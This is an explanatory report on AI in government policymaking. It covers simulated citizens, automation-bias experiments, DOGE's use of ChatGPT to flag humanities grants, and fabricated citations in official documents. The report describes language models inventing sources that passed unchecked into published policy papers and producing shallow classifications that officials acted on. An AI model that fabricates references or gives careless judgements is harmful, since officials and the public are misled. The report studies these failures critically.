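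Participants did the tasks again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her simulation matches 68 of the original 100, the simulation's normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* gives 85% as the study's overall result on the General Social Survey, and later papers often repeat this figure.

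A reader could easily take 85% to mean that the simulation gets 85% of answers right. A revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. Dividing them by the participants' own consistency puts them on the normalised scale:

| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
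| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that predicted the most common answer for everyone would score 75% without any information about individuals. A demographic persona, which many simulations use, adds about one point. The interviews add considerably more, so they contain information about individuals that the language model can use.

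The games are more relevant to policy than the survey, because participants' choices affected how much money they received. The interviews and survey answers did not help predict those choices. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when the researchers used people's first choices to predict their second. The simulated players were also too rational, choosing whatever earned them the most money more often than real people did. This should worry a finance ministry, which mostly wants to know what people will do with their money.

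### Predictions about real policies

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) test language models on real AI policies. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and similar documents, and had people code 679 cases from public records. The test policies date from 2024 or later. Each model is given a policy's name and a summary with no hints of the outcome, and in some tests also records from before the decision. The model predicts whether the policy was adopted, which of 34 kinds of actor the policy affected, and whether it helped or harmed each one. Most of these actors are institutions, such as regulators and chipmakers, so the results are better evidence about the method than about simulated citizens.

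The adoption score averages the share of adopted policies and the share of failed policies that the model predicted correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. A single model scored 0.80 when given only the policy and 0.89 when also given earlier events. But a baseline that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so much of the model's apparent skill may come from information about which governments tend to adopt what they propose.

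The score for identifying affected actors is called F1. If a policy affects five actors, and a model names ten, including three of the five, then 30% of its answers are right and it has found 60% of what it should have found. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.4. For the question of help or harm, the score averages the F1 for each direction. Without any extra training, the methods compare as follows:

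| Method | Who is affected | Helped or harmed |
|---|---|---|
| One model considers all actors together | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| A separate agent for each actor | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Separate agents see each other's positions and revise once | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents exchange messages for three rounds | not given | 0.70 |

The interacting agents did not beat the single model. An agent that considers only its own interests claims far too often that a policy affects it. Whether a policy helps or harms someone also depends on its effects on others, since a rule that restricts online platforms may benefit their users. Messages between agents give them some of this context but seldom change their positions. In one run on America's 2022 limits on chip exports to China, ten agents sent each other 270 arguments over ten rounds, and none changed its position. Extra training on past cases was more useful,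 and in a separate comparison it raised a small model's score on judging whether a policy helps or harms from 0.60 to 0.72.

Le and colleagues still value the agents for showing who might work with whom. In a simulation of an American programme to give researchers computing power, the agents for Nvidia and Microsoft independently chose each other as partners. Both real companies did commit resources, but each made its commitment to a government programme, alongside four others, and they had not made a deal with each other.

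### A digital twin of the Emirates

Koaik and colleagues, who work for the consultancy PwC, tried to predict the behaviour of a whole population. They simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic and compared the results with Google's mobility data, which show how visits to six kinds of place changed from early 2020. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite played ten personas. Each prompt gave the date and the strictness of the rules, and each persona answered with probabilities, such as that of going to work. The researchers calibrated the answers on data from April 2020 to March 2021 and tested them on dates from October 2021 onwards. The baseline was a statistical model that used past policies and the calendar. The table gives the typical error in percentage points:

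| Kind of place | Statistical baseline | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

On average, the digital twin's error is 20.7% smaller than the baseline's, but it is more accurate in only three of the six categories. Its whole advantage comes from workplaces; without them, its average error is 29.4 points and the baseline's is 24.9. The baseline's error for workplaces is 70 points, which suggests that it failed there. Koaik and colleagues also describe a simpler baseline, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, but they report no score for it. The test covered only ten dates.

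Most of the accuracy came from calibration. Without it, the average error was 78.3 points, so the personas' raw answers were useless as predictions. Ten personas predicted better than one, whose error after calibration was 32.2 points, about the same as the baseline's.

### What a good score can hide

Google released this version of Gemini years after the period it was predicting, so its predictions may partly reflect outcomes in its training data. Withholding later records from the prompt does not remove them from that data. Le and colleagues therefore use an old version of GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021, as their main model. Testing newer models requires newer policies, and a bill counts as failed only once its legislature has adjourned. They found only three failed measures recent enough for a clean test of whether models predict adoption.

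*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. Imam trained a language model on published survey results from about 40 European countries to predict how groups differ from their national average. On questions he had left out of the training data, its error was 12% smaller than a statistical model's. But on surveys conducted after the underlying language model's release, it did worse than a rule that repeated each group's last known difference from the average. Most of these surveys repeated old questions, which favours that rule, but officials often have old survey results to work from too.

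A separate problem is that simulated people vary too little. Suppose half the drivers in the district would give up driving into town at a toll of €1, and the other half only at €5, but the simulated drivers all give up at €3. The average is right, but the simulation predicts that nobody will stop driving at a toll of €2 and that everybody will at €4. In reality, half would stop at either toll. Park and colleagues confirmed that demographic personas vary too little. Adding interviews and survey answers removed 57% of the shortfall in variety.

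Simulated people are also too consistent. Their opinions line up with their politics more closely than real people's do, so a simulated conservative is likely to hold every view expected of a conservative. The risk of caricature is greatest for minorities. According to Stanford University's summary of the 2024 study, interviews reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. A council that cannot afford a thousand two-hour interviews will have to use short personas, which produce the worst distortions.

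Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Le and colleagues added detailed descriptions of the actors' interests, the score for help or harm rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.61 to 0.45 with DeepSeek's model. In another simulation of the chip controls, the agents formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. After the researchers told every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. When Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added a paragraph to their mayor's prompt explaining how epidemics spread, infections over the simulated year fell by about a third. A better result is reasonable because the paragraph contained useful information, but a ministry could choose among many such paragraphs to get the answer it wants.

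Researchers often judge simulations by whether they look realistic. In *Generative Agents*, 100 people compared characters' answers for believability, which suited the paper's aim of creating believable characters. A forecast needs to be tested against how people actually respond. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies of such agents, 15 of which tested them only for plausibility.

Even a precise estimate may not have been tested against real behaviour. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used their own epidemic simulator to test AI advisers that spread incoming travel to American states differently over the weeks of 2020. They report up to 63.7% fewer infections in a state than actually occurred, but the simulated travellers moved as the advisers directed. Real travellers might have ignored the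 new quotas or changed their route, and a government would need to know how people would respond.

### Uses that need less accuracy

Defenders of simulated publics reply that a simulation can be useful without being an accurate forecast. Li and colleagues tested WhatIf with five emergency planners from one university, who used it to plan the evacuation of a graduation ceremony with 12,278 simulated people. Working individually on a simulated attack by a gunman, the planners made 259 changes, such as moving police officers or rewording an announcement, and watched what happened. One of them noticed that people who needed a ramp were crossing the entire stadium because there was only one accessible exit. The team had never raised this problem in its usual discussion exercises.

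The planners could check this discovery on a map, so it did not depend on whether the simulated crowd behaved realistically. In other respects the crowd was unrealistic. Faced with a gunman, the agents gathered in orderly groups because they were trying to agree before they moved. One planner recognised that real people would panic, and another complained that the agents' answers were too similar. An official without the planners' professional knowledge of crowds might have believed what she saw. Li and colleagues do not offer the results as forecasts. They also had no comparison group, so the planners might have found the problem with the ramp just as quickly by studying a floor plan.

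In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) argue for inexpensive early screening of policies. They had 31 proposals for limiting political manipulation with AI, which can be combined in more than two billion ways, far too many to test each in a trial. Their language model takes a short story about the harm, rewrites it as if a set of proposals were in force, and rates how severe and widespread the harm now seems. A search program then looks for promising combinations by weighing these ratings against experts' estimates of cost and ordinary people's support for each proposal. They stress that the ratings measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and that the method should only help policymakers decide what to study further.

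Screening policies by simulation can be worthwhile even with many mistakes. Suppose a ministry has 20 options, four of which would work, and a simulation keeps 80% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones. On average, about ten options remain, including about three of the four good ones. This roughly halves the cost of pilots and loses about one good policy, which is worthwhile if the mistakes are random. But if the language model's predictions are wrong about the same group every time, the ministry will keep rejecting policies that would have helped that group, and it won't discover the error because it never pilots those policies.

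### Predicting before the policy starts

A convincing test has to begin before the policy starts. The ministry would fix the language model, personas and prompts, then publish its prediction with a range of error and a rule for scoring it. It would also publish at least one simple prediction for comparison, such as last year's figure or an estimate from an older model. Someone outside the ministry would then measure what people did, preferably also in places without the policy, since behaviour may change for other reasons.

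Imam has prepared a test much like this for a planned metro closure that will last several months. A conventional estimate of how travellers respond to longer journeys implies that 9.3% of affected riders will change their behaviour. Imam's language model adjusts that estimate to 11.8%, with a stronger response from riders under 40. Without the estimate, the model predicts 45%, and nearly the same response to short and long delays. Imam published the main figures and a cryptographic hash of the full prediction and scoring rule, which would no longer match if he altered the file. This precaution is welcome because he founded the company that sells the simulation, but an outsider should do the scoring. The test will also need a lot of data, since a random survey of 1,000 affected riders has a margin of error of nearly two points either way and could barely distinguish 11.8% from 9.3%.

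Le and colleagues have recorded 68 predictions about measures that were still pending, and plan to score the predictions after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The scores will test whether a model can predict which measures are adopted, which is easier to observe than how people respond to them.

It is unclear whether any government has published a test of this kind for simulated citizens. Governments can publish their errors, as the Congressional Budget Office does for its budget projections. A transport authority that closes part of a line every few months could build up a useful record within a few years, but a ministry that reforms pensions once in a generation would have to rely on a method tested on metro closures. People may think about their pensions very differently from getting to work.

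## Whether officials notice wrong advice and can work without it

Officials may not notice when a conflict warning, a jobs estimate or a survey of simulated voters is wrong. Psychologists have often found automation bias in pilots and medical staff, and critics of machine advice expect it in civil servants too. But in the best-known experiments on public decisions, most people overruled the software.

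### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, based their scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record. Participants in the Netherlands played members of a school board, a role that Dutch parents and other volunteers can hold in real life, and chose which of three new teachers not to keep. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told all participants that the score was 95% accurate, but told half that an algorithm had produced it and the other half that consultants had.

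The score and the evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation, and a teacher with a higher score had the worst one. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
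| 2, March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by comparing how readily people follow an algorithm and human experts who give the same advice. The differences in the first two studies could be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less than the experts. The comparison would not detect people who defer too much to both, but there cannot have been many, since around nine in ten participants overrode the score whether it came from the algorithm or the experts.

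It is less clear that participants judged well. The scenario had no right answer, and anyone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a good reason to give the score more weight than most people did. The task was also easy in one respect, because the evidence against the score was in the same small table and participants had no deadline. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow once officials have worked with a reliable system for some time.

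### Does a score count for more when it fits a stereotype?

In the second and third studies, half the participants saw the lowest score beside a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. The researchers counted only the answers of people of Dutch descent. In the second study, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher if she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. This is selective adherence, since the same score had more influence when it matched a stereotype. Among the civil servants in the third study, however, 5.0% dismissed her if she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% if she had a Dutch one.

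The second study is weaker evidence about software than it seems. Its result is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which the researchers could use because they had predicted the direction in advance. Nearly all the difference came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to establish whether the two groups really differed.

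Between the second and third studies, a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when it selected claims for officials to examine by hand. The country's data protection authority found that the officials' investigations discriminated too. The tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin, and its repayment demands bankrupted some of them.

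Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe that the scandal made the civil servants more alert. Those who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms were about as likely to follow the algorithm's advice as the experts' advice, which fits this explanation. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. In either case, their answers are weak evidence of how officials behave in ordinary times. The tax officials had real files and still failed to correct a biased algorithm.

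Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, provides some field evidence of selective adherence. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. The judges released more people at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant than for a black one.

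### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Experiments that do find over-reliance often give people less time or a harder task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then saw an answer recommended by an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and changed their own answer in 23% of rounds.

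People switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in the harder rounds. The harder rounds always came second, so tiredness may have contributed. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

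But switching was sometimes right, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since the average participant identified only 53% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, even with no time limit.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike.

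Military training may explain this, although Kahn and colleagues cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public, when many more people had used AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, so it is weak evidence that officials might lose as much by distrusting software as by trusting it. It seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the beginning. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which makes about 524 rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 that Kahn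 and colleagues analysed. A cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected good advice.

People can cause deaths by trusting a system that is wrong or by disregarding one that is right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft, and their operators followed a practice of trusting the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although the ship's computer system, by Kahn and colleagues' account, had correctly identified it as civilian.

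### Telling good advice from bad

We can learn little from how often people override advice unless we also know whether the advice was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of all cases and right advice in 20.8%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice, but with their overrides they were right at most 63.9% of the time (75 − 20.8 + 9.7).

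A richer interface changed how much people trusted the AI but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes. Under one version, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Under another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found something similar when people used a chatbot to search for information. Trust in the chatbot made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

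The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. This fits the experiments, in which the Dutch participants could see the contrary evidence in one sentence, while the aircraft spotters had to compare shapes within seconds. Expertise helps if it lets a person check the answer, as it did for the cadets, but general familiarity with AI may only make people more confident.

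Language models can also make public services more accurate. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examines how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of non-profit caseworkers, who may have to guide clients through a dozen or more American benefit programmes with complicated rules. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. The gains were largest in the most difficult cases, which are probably also the ones where caseworkers are least able to notice a wrong suggestion. A benefits office would therefore want to know separately how accurate caseworkers were when the chatbot was wrong.

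Better software may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed automation's errors more often when its accuracy was always high than when it varied. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 20 of 100 cases and an official catches half of the errors, leaving 10. A better program is wrong in only 4 cases, but the official has learned to trust it and catches only one error, leaving 3. The public is better off with the second program, but a ministry should not defend it by saying that the official will catch its mistakes.

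### Scoring jobseekers in Poland and Austria

Officials in real offices use the same software every day and answer to a manager. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions about education, health, readiness to work and other subjects. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile, rated furthest from finding work, had access to very few forms of support. Counsellors could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Critics attributed this to a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

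The low figure might have a more innocent explanation. Counsellors who disagreed with the program could influence a jobseeker's answers before the computer scored them, and the records would not count this as an override. Counsellors would also have little to correct if the program sorted nearly everyone sensibly, but it would be surprising if a 24-question form did so well. If it misjudged only 10% of people, counsellors corrected at most about one mistake in 17.

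The scheme ended in December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not just a ministerial regulation, had to define what data the government collected for profiling. The objection that stopped the scheme therefore concerned its legal basis and had little to do with the counsellors' judgement of individual cases.

Austria's public employment service planned a more sophisticated system based on the records of earlier jobseekers. It put people in the top group if they had at least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months, and in the bottom group if they had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everybody else was in the middle group. The service meant to concentrate expensive training on the middle group, because people in the top group would probably find work anyway and training would seldom be enough for those in the bottom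 group. The formula gave women and older people lower scores because fewer of them had found work in the past.

Caseworkers were to make the final decision. Austria's data protection authority halted the scheme in August 2020, shortly before its planned national launch. A court overturned the ban that December, and a higher court overturned that judgment three years later. The dispute was partly about whether caseworkers would simply adopt the score in practice. The launch planned for 2021 never took place, so there is no Austrian override rate from routine use to compare with Poland's.

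### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Early in 2025, two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The president had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the two employees fed descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

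ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an inclusive experience for visitors. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed scores of Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Its analysis of a study of the plastics industry consisted only of a hashtag. DOGE accepted these answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

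The DOGE employees should have read the grant files themselves or asked the staff who knew the projects. But they were hardly deferring to ChatGPT against their own judgement. One of them testified that it was right to cancel the grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. They had come to cut grants, and they used ChatGPT to produce reasons quickly. This is close to the political use of models that King and Kraemer described. A more accurate chatbot would probably not have saved the grant for the film about Colfax, since almost any work about race relates to DEI in some way.

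In May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional, because they punished disfavoured ideas and treated grants differently for mentioning a race or gender. The court rejected the government's argument that the exchange with ChatGPT merely gave context. It held that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The court could assign responsibility easily because it had the prompts and answers, which were unusually frank about the government's motives. In this case, those records prevented the outcome critics fear, in which nobody is responsible for a language model's advice.

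### Footnotes that nobody looked up

Language models sometimes invent publications, including their authors and journals. Anyone can detect these by searching for the title, so invented citations are a good test of whether officials check anything at all. iAfrica and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes several official documents that contained them.

| Document | Fault | Who should have checked | Who noticed |
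|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | The ministry's drafters and quality reviewers | A civil rights group and journalists |
| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | False references and allegedly invented quotations | Deloitte, then the department | Academics and a newspaper |
| A threat report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong | The agency's authors and editors | University researchers |
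| US health department funding notices, June 2026 | 5 of 7 citations on one topic false or misattributed | The department's officials | A lawyer for the other side |

Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, withdrew the AI policy the same month. He said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification, and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Looking up 20 of the 67 sources at random would have given officials an 89% chance of finding at least one that did not exist.

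Deloitte, the consultancy, admitted to the Australian government that generative AI had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list of a report for the employment department. It published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. The department had paid for expert analysis and apparently trusted the references without checking them. A health report that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had the same problem. Officials still need to check a consultant's work, because the consultant's staff may be using the same chatbots as their own.

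The American notices required organisations funded to prevent teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy". By law, three-quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes rigorously shown to work, so the department needed good evidence for its new requirement. Two of the papers cited in the notices did not exist. Three others had real authors but the wrong journals, and the articles they probably referred to did not support the claims. Judge Christopher Cooper described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", although nobody has proved that the department used AI.

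Outsiders noticed the errors in all four cases. King and Kraemer expected political opponents to do this kind of checking, and the lawyer in the American case had an obvious reason to look up every footnote. But outsiders can only check what they can read. The intelligence report about the Chinese ship's cargo was secret, so only officials could have found its error. The same is true of the many summaries and briefings that ministers read and departments never publish. Some of these probably also contain invented evidence, and nobody knows how many.

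### Evidence on lost skill

The critics' fear that officials will lose their skills is hard to test in a ministry, and the clearest measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, in examinations without the AI, the figure was 22.4%. The two groups were different patients and the study was not a randomised trial, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall.

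In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

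Policy analysis differs from both medicine and schoolwork, and it is hard to find a study that measured analysts' skills before and after their department adopted a language model. The medical result suggests that experienced people can lose a skill quickly, while the school experiment suggests that beginners may never acquire it. The second problem may be worse for a ministry, because its junior analysts learn the subject by writing the summaries and first drafts that a chatbot now writes in seconds.

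In the Los Angeles pilot, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, which is some evidence against growing dependence.

People can also come to depend on software without losing any skills. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, raises the possibility that rising expectations are absorbing the time AI saves. Suppose an analyst used to write two briefings a week and now writes four with a chatbot's help. Once her manager plans on four, she cannot go back to working without it, even if she still writes as well as before.

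### The 2025 Spending Review

In June 2025 the British government set out its departments' budgets for the next few years. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that officials used AI to analyse the departments' funding bids. He concludes that foreign-made software now helps determine how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals.

How serious this is depends on what the software did. If it summarised the bids, a Treasury official could compare a summary with the original, though a busy one might not. Even a summary can affect the result if it leaves out the best argument for a bid. If the software scored or ranked the bids, somebody had to decide how much a hospital counts against a prison, and ministers ought to have known who.

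The Treasury probably did not depend on AI for this work, since it had carried out the previous full review in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It may find it harder to work without AI in future. In the 2025 review, the Treasury told departments to cut their administration budgets by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30, and ministers hoped that AI would help. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called it a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. If departments dismiss analysts to make these savings, they will have fewer people who can check the software or do the work without it.

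Dunn goes further and describes a quiet handover of control within government. His interviewees, most of whom asked not to be named, included both AI enthusiasts and people who feared the political influence of AI's owners. Their accounts are good evidence that insiders take dependence on AI seriously, but weaker evidence that it already exists.

### Foreign suppliers

Dunn is also concerned that Britain does not control the technology, because the products it uses are built on American and Chinese models. Europe has its own developers, such as Mistral in France, but the multi-country survey found that three American products, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, dominate public-sector use. Workers have mostly adopted these products individually, so they can switch to others quickly, but their department may not know which ones its advice comes from.

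An AI company can withdraw a model at short notice. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT about two weeks after announcing the change, although software developers could still use GPT-4o. Someone who used ChatGPT to polish letters would hardly have noticed, but a team that had carefully tested its prompts on GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have had to repeat the tests on another model or could no longer be sure that the answers were good enough.

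Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to switch to a German provider's office software. A ministry that runs its analysis on an American company's computers is exposed to the same kind of pressure, although this case involved email rather than advice. The ministry can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of an openly published model on its own machines, if it has staff who can run it.

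The best-documented British case of dependence on software long predates language models. Faulty data from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, helped convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. The state-owned Post Office now knows how Horizon failed, but it has repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract because its branches cannot do their accounts without such a system and a replacement is not ready.

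No ministry is known to depend on a language model to this extent. Most current uses are tasks, such as drafting, summarising and sorting, that officials did themselves a few years ago and could do again, though more slowly. A department could test whether this is still true by switching off its chatbots for a week and seeing which work stops.

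## What oversight would have to do

Even enthusiastic supporters of simulation in government want a person to make the final decision. The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026) describes a proposal from the former British prime minister's institute to build AI simulation into the centre of government, rather than rely on separate tools or small experiments. Ministers would test a policy's probable consequences before committing to it, but they would still make the decision and bear democratic responsibility for it.

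That plan works only if somebody catches the software's mistakes, and no one person can catch every kind. A caseworker may notice that a recommendation is wrong for her client, but finding a faulty formula in a spreadsheet takes another modeller. If a whole department shares a bad assumption, probably only an outsider will dispute it. None of these people can help if the supplier withdraws the system and nobody remembers how to work without it.

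### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any case, and to stop the system.

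The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, because two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch half of the false matches would together catch 75% if their errors were independent, but only 50% if they missed the same ones, for example because the same blurred photographs misled them both.

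Awareness of automation bias does little for a reviewer who has no time to open the file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The supplier does not decide how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, or whether her manager resents her overruling the computer. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This fills part of the gap, but it would not guarantee a counsellor in a Polish job centre more time with each client.

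There is also no agreed way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough. Airport security software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. A planning office could plant errors in its automated advice in the same way, provided that someone removes them before a decision takes effect. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her true success rate is probably between 48% and 85%. A test of this size would identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but it could not distinguish a good reviewer from an average one.

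### Policy simulation and the high-risk list

Article 14 probably does not apply to most policy simulation. Many policy models may not count as AI systems under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to *What is an AI system?*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidelines exclude Excel formulas, linear regression and simple statistical prediction. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, quotes a further exclusion for systems that only carry out rules written by people. On this reading, the Act would not cover World3 or a tax microsimulation.

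The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that these exclusions contradict the Act's preamble. According to the guidelines, some excluded methods can draw inferences, yet long use is a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The council is right that age is a poor test, since officials can rely too much on an old equation as easily as on a new one.

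A simulation that uses a language model is much more likely to be an AI system, but it is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces that list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. Estimating what a proposed law would do is not on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The European Commission also gives examples, which show where it draws the line:

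| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether one person should get unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's claim | Yes |
| Summarises medical reports that the caseworker must also review | No, exempt as a narrow task |
| Recommends where to send crews to fight a wildfire | Yes |
| Predicts how a wildfire might spread, without sending anyone | No |
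| Simulates how customers would respond to new prices | No |

By the same reasoning, a chatbot that recommends refusing one woman's benefit is high-risk, but a simulation that recommends cutting the benefit for a million people probably is not. A minister's proposal still has to get through parliament, whereas the woman faces the caseworker alone. That is a fair defence of the distinction if members of parliament can examine the simulation, but Article 14 does not give them access to it.

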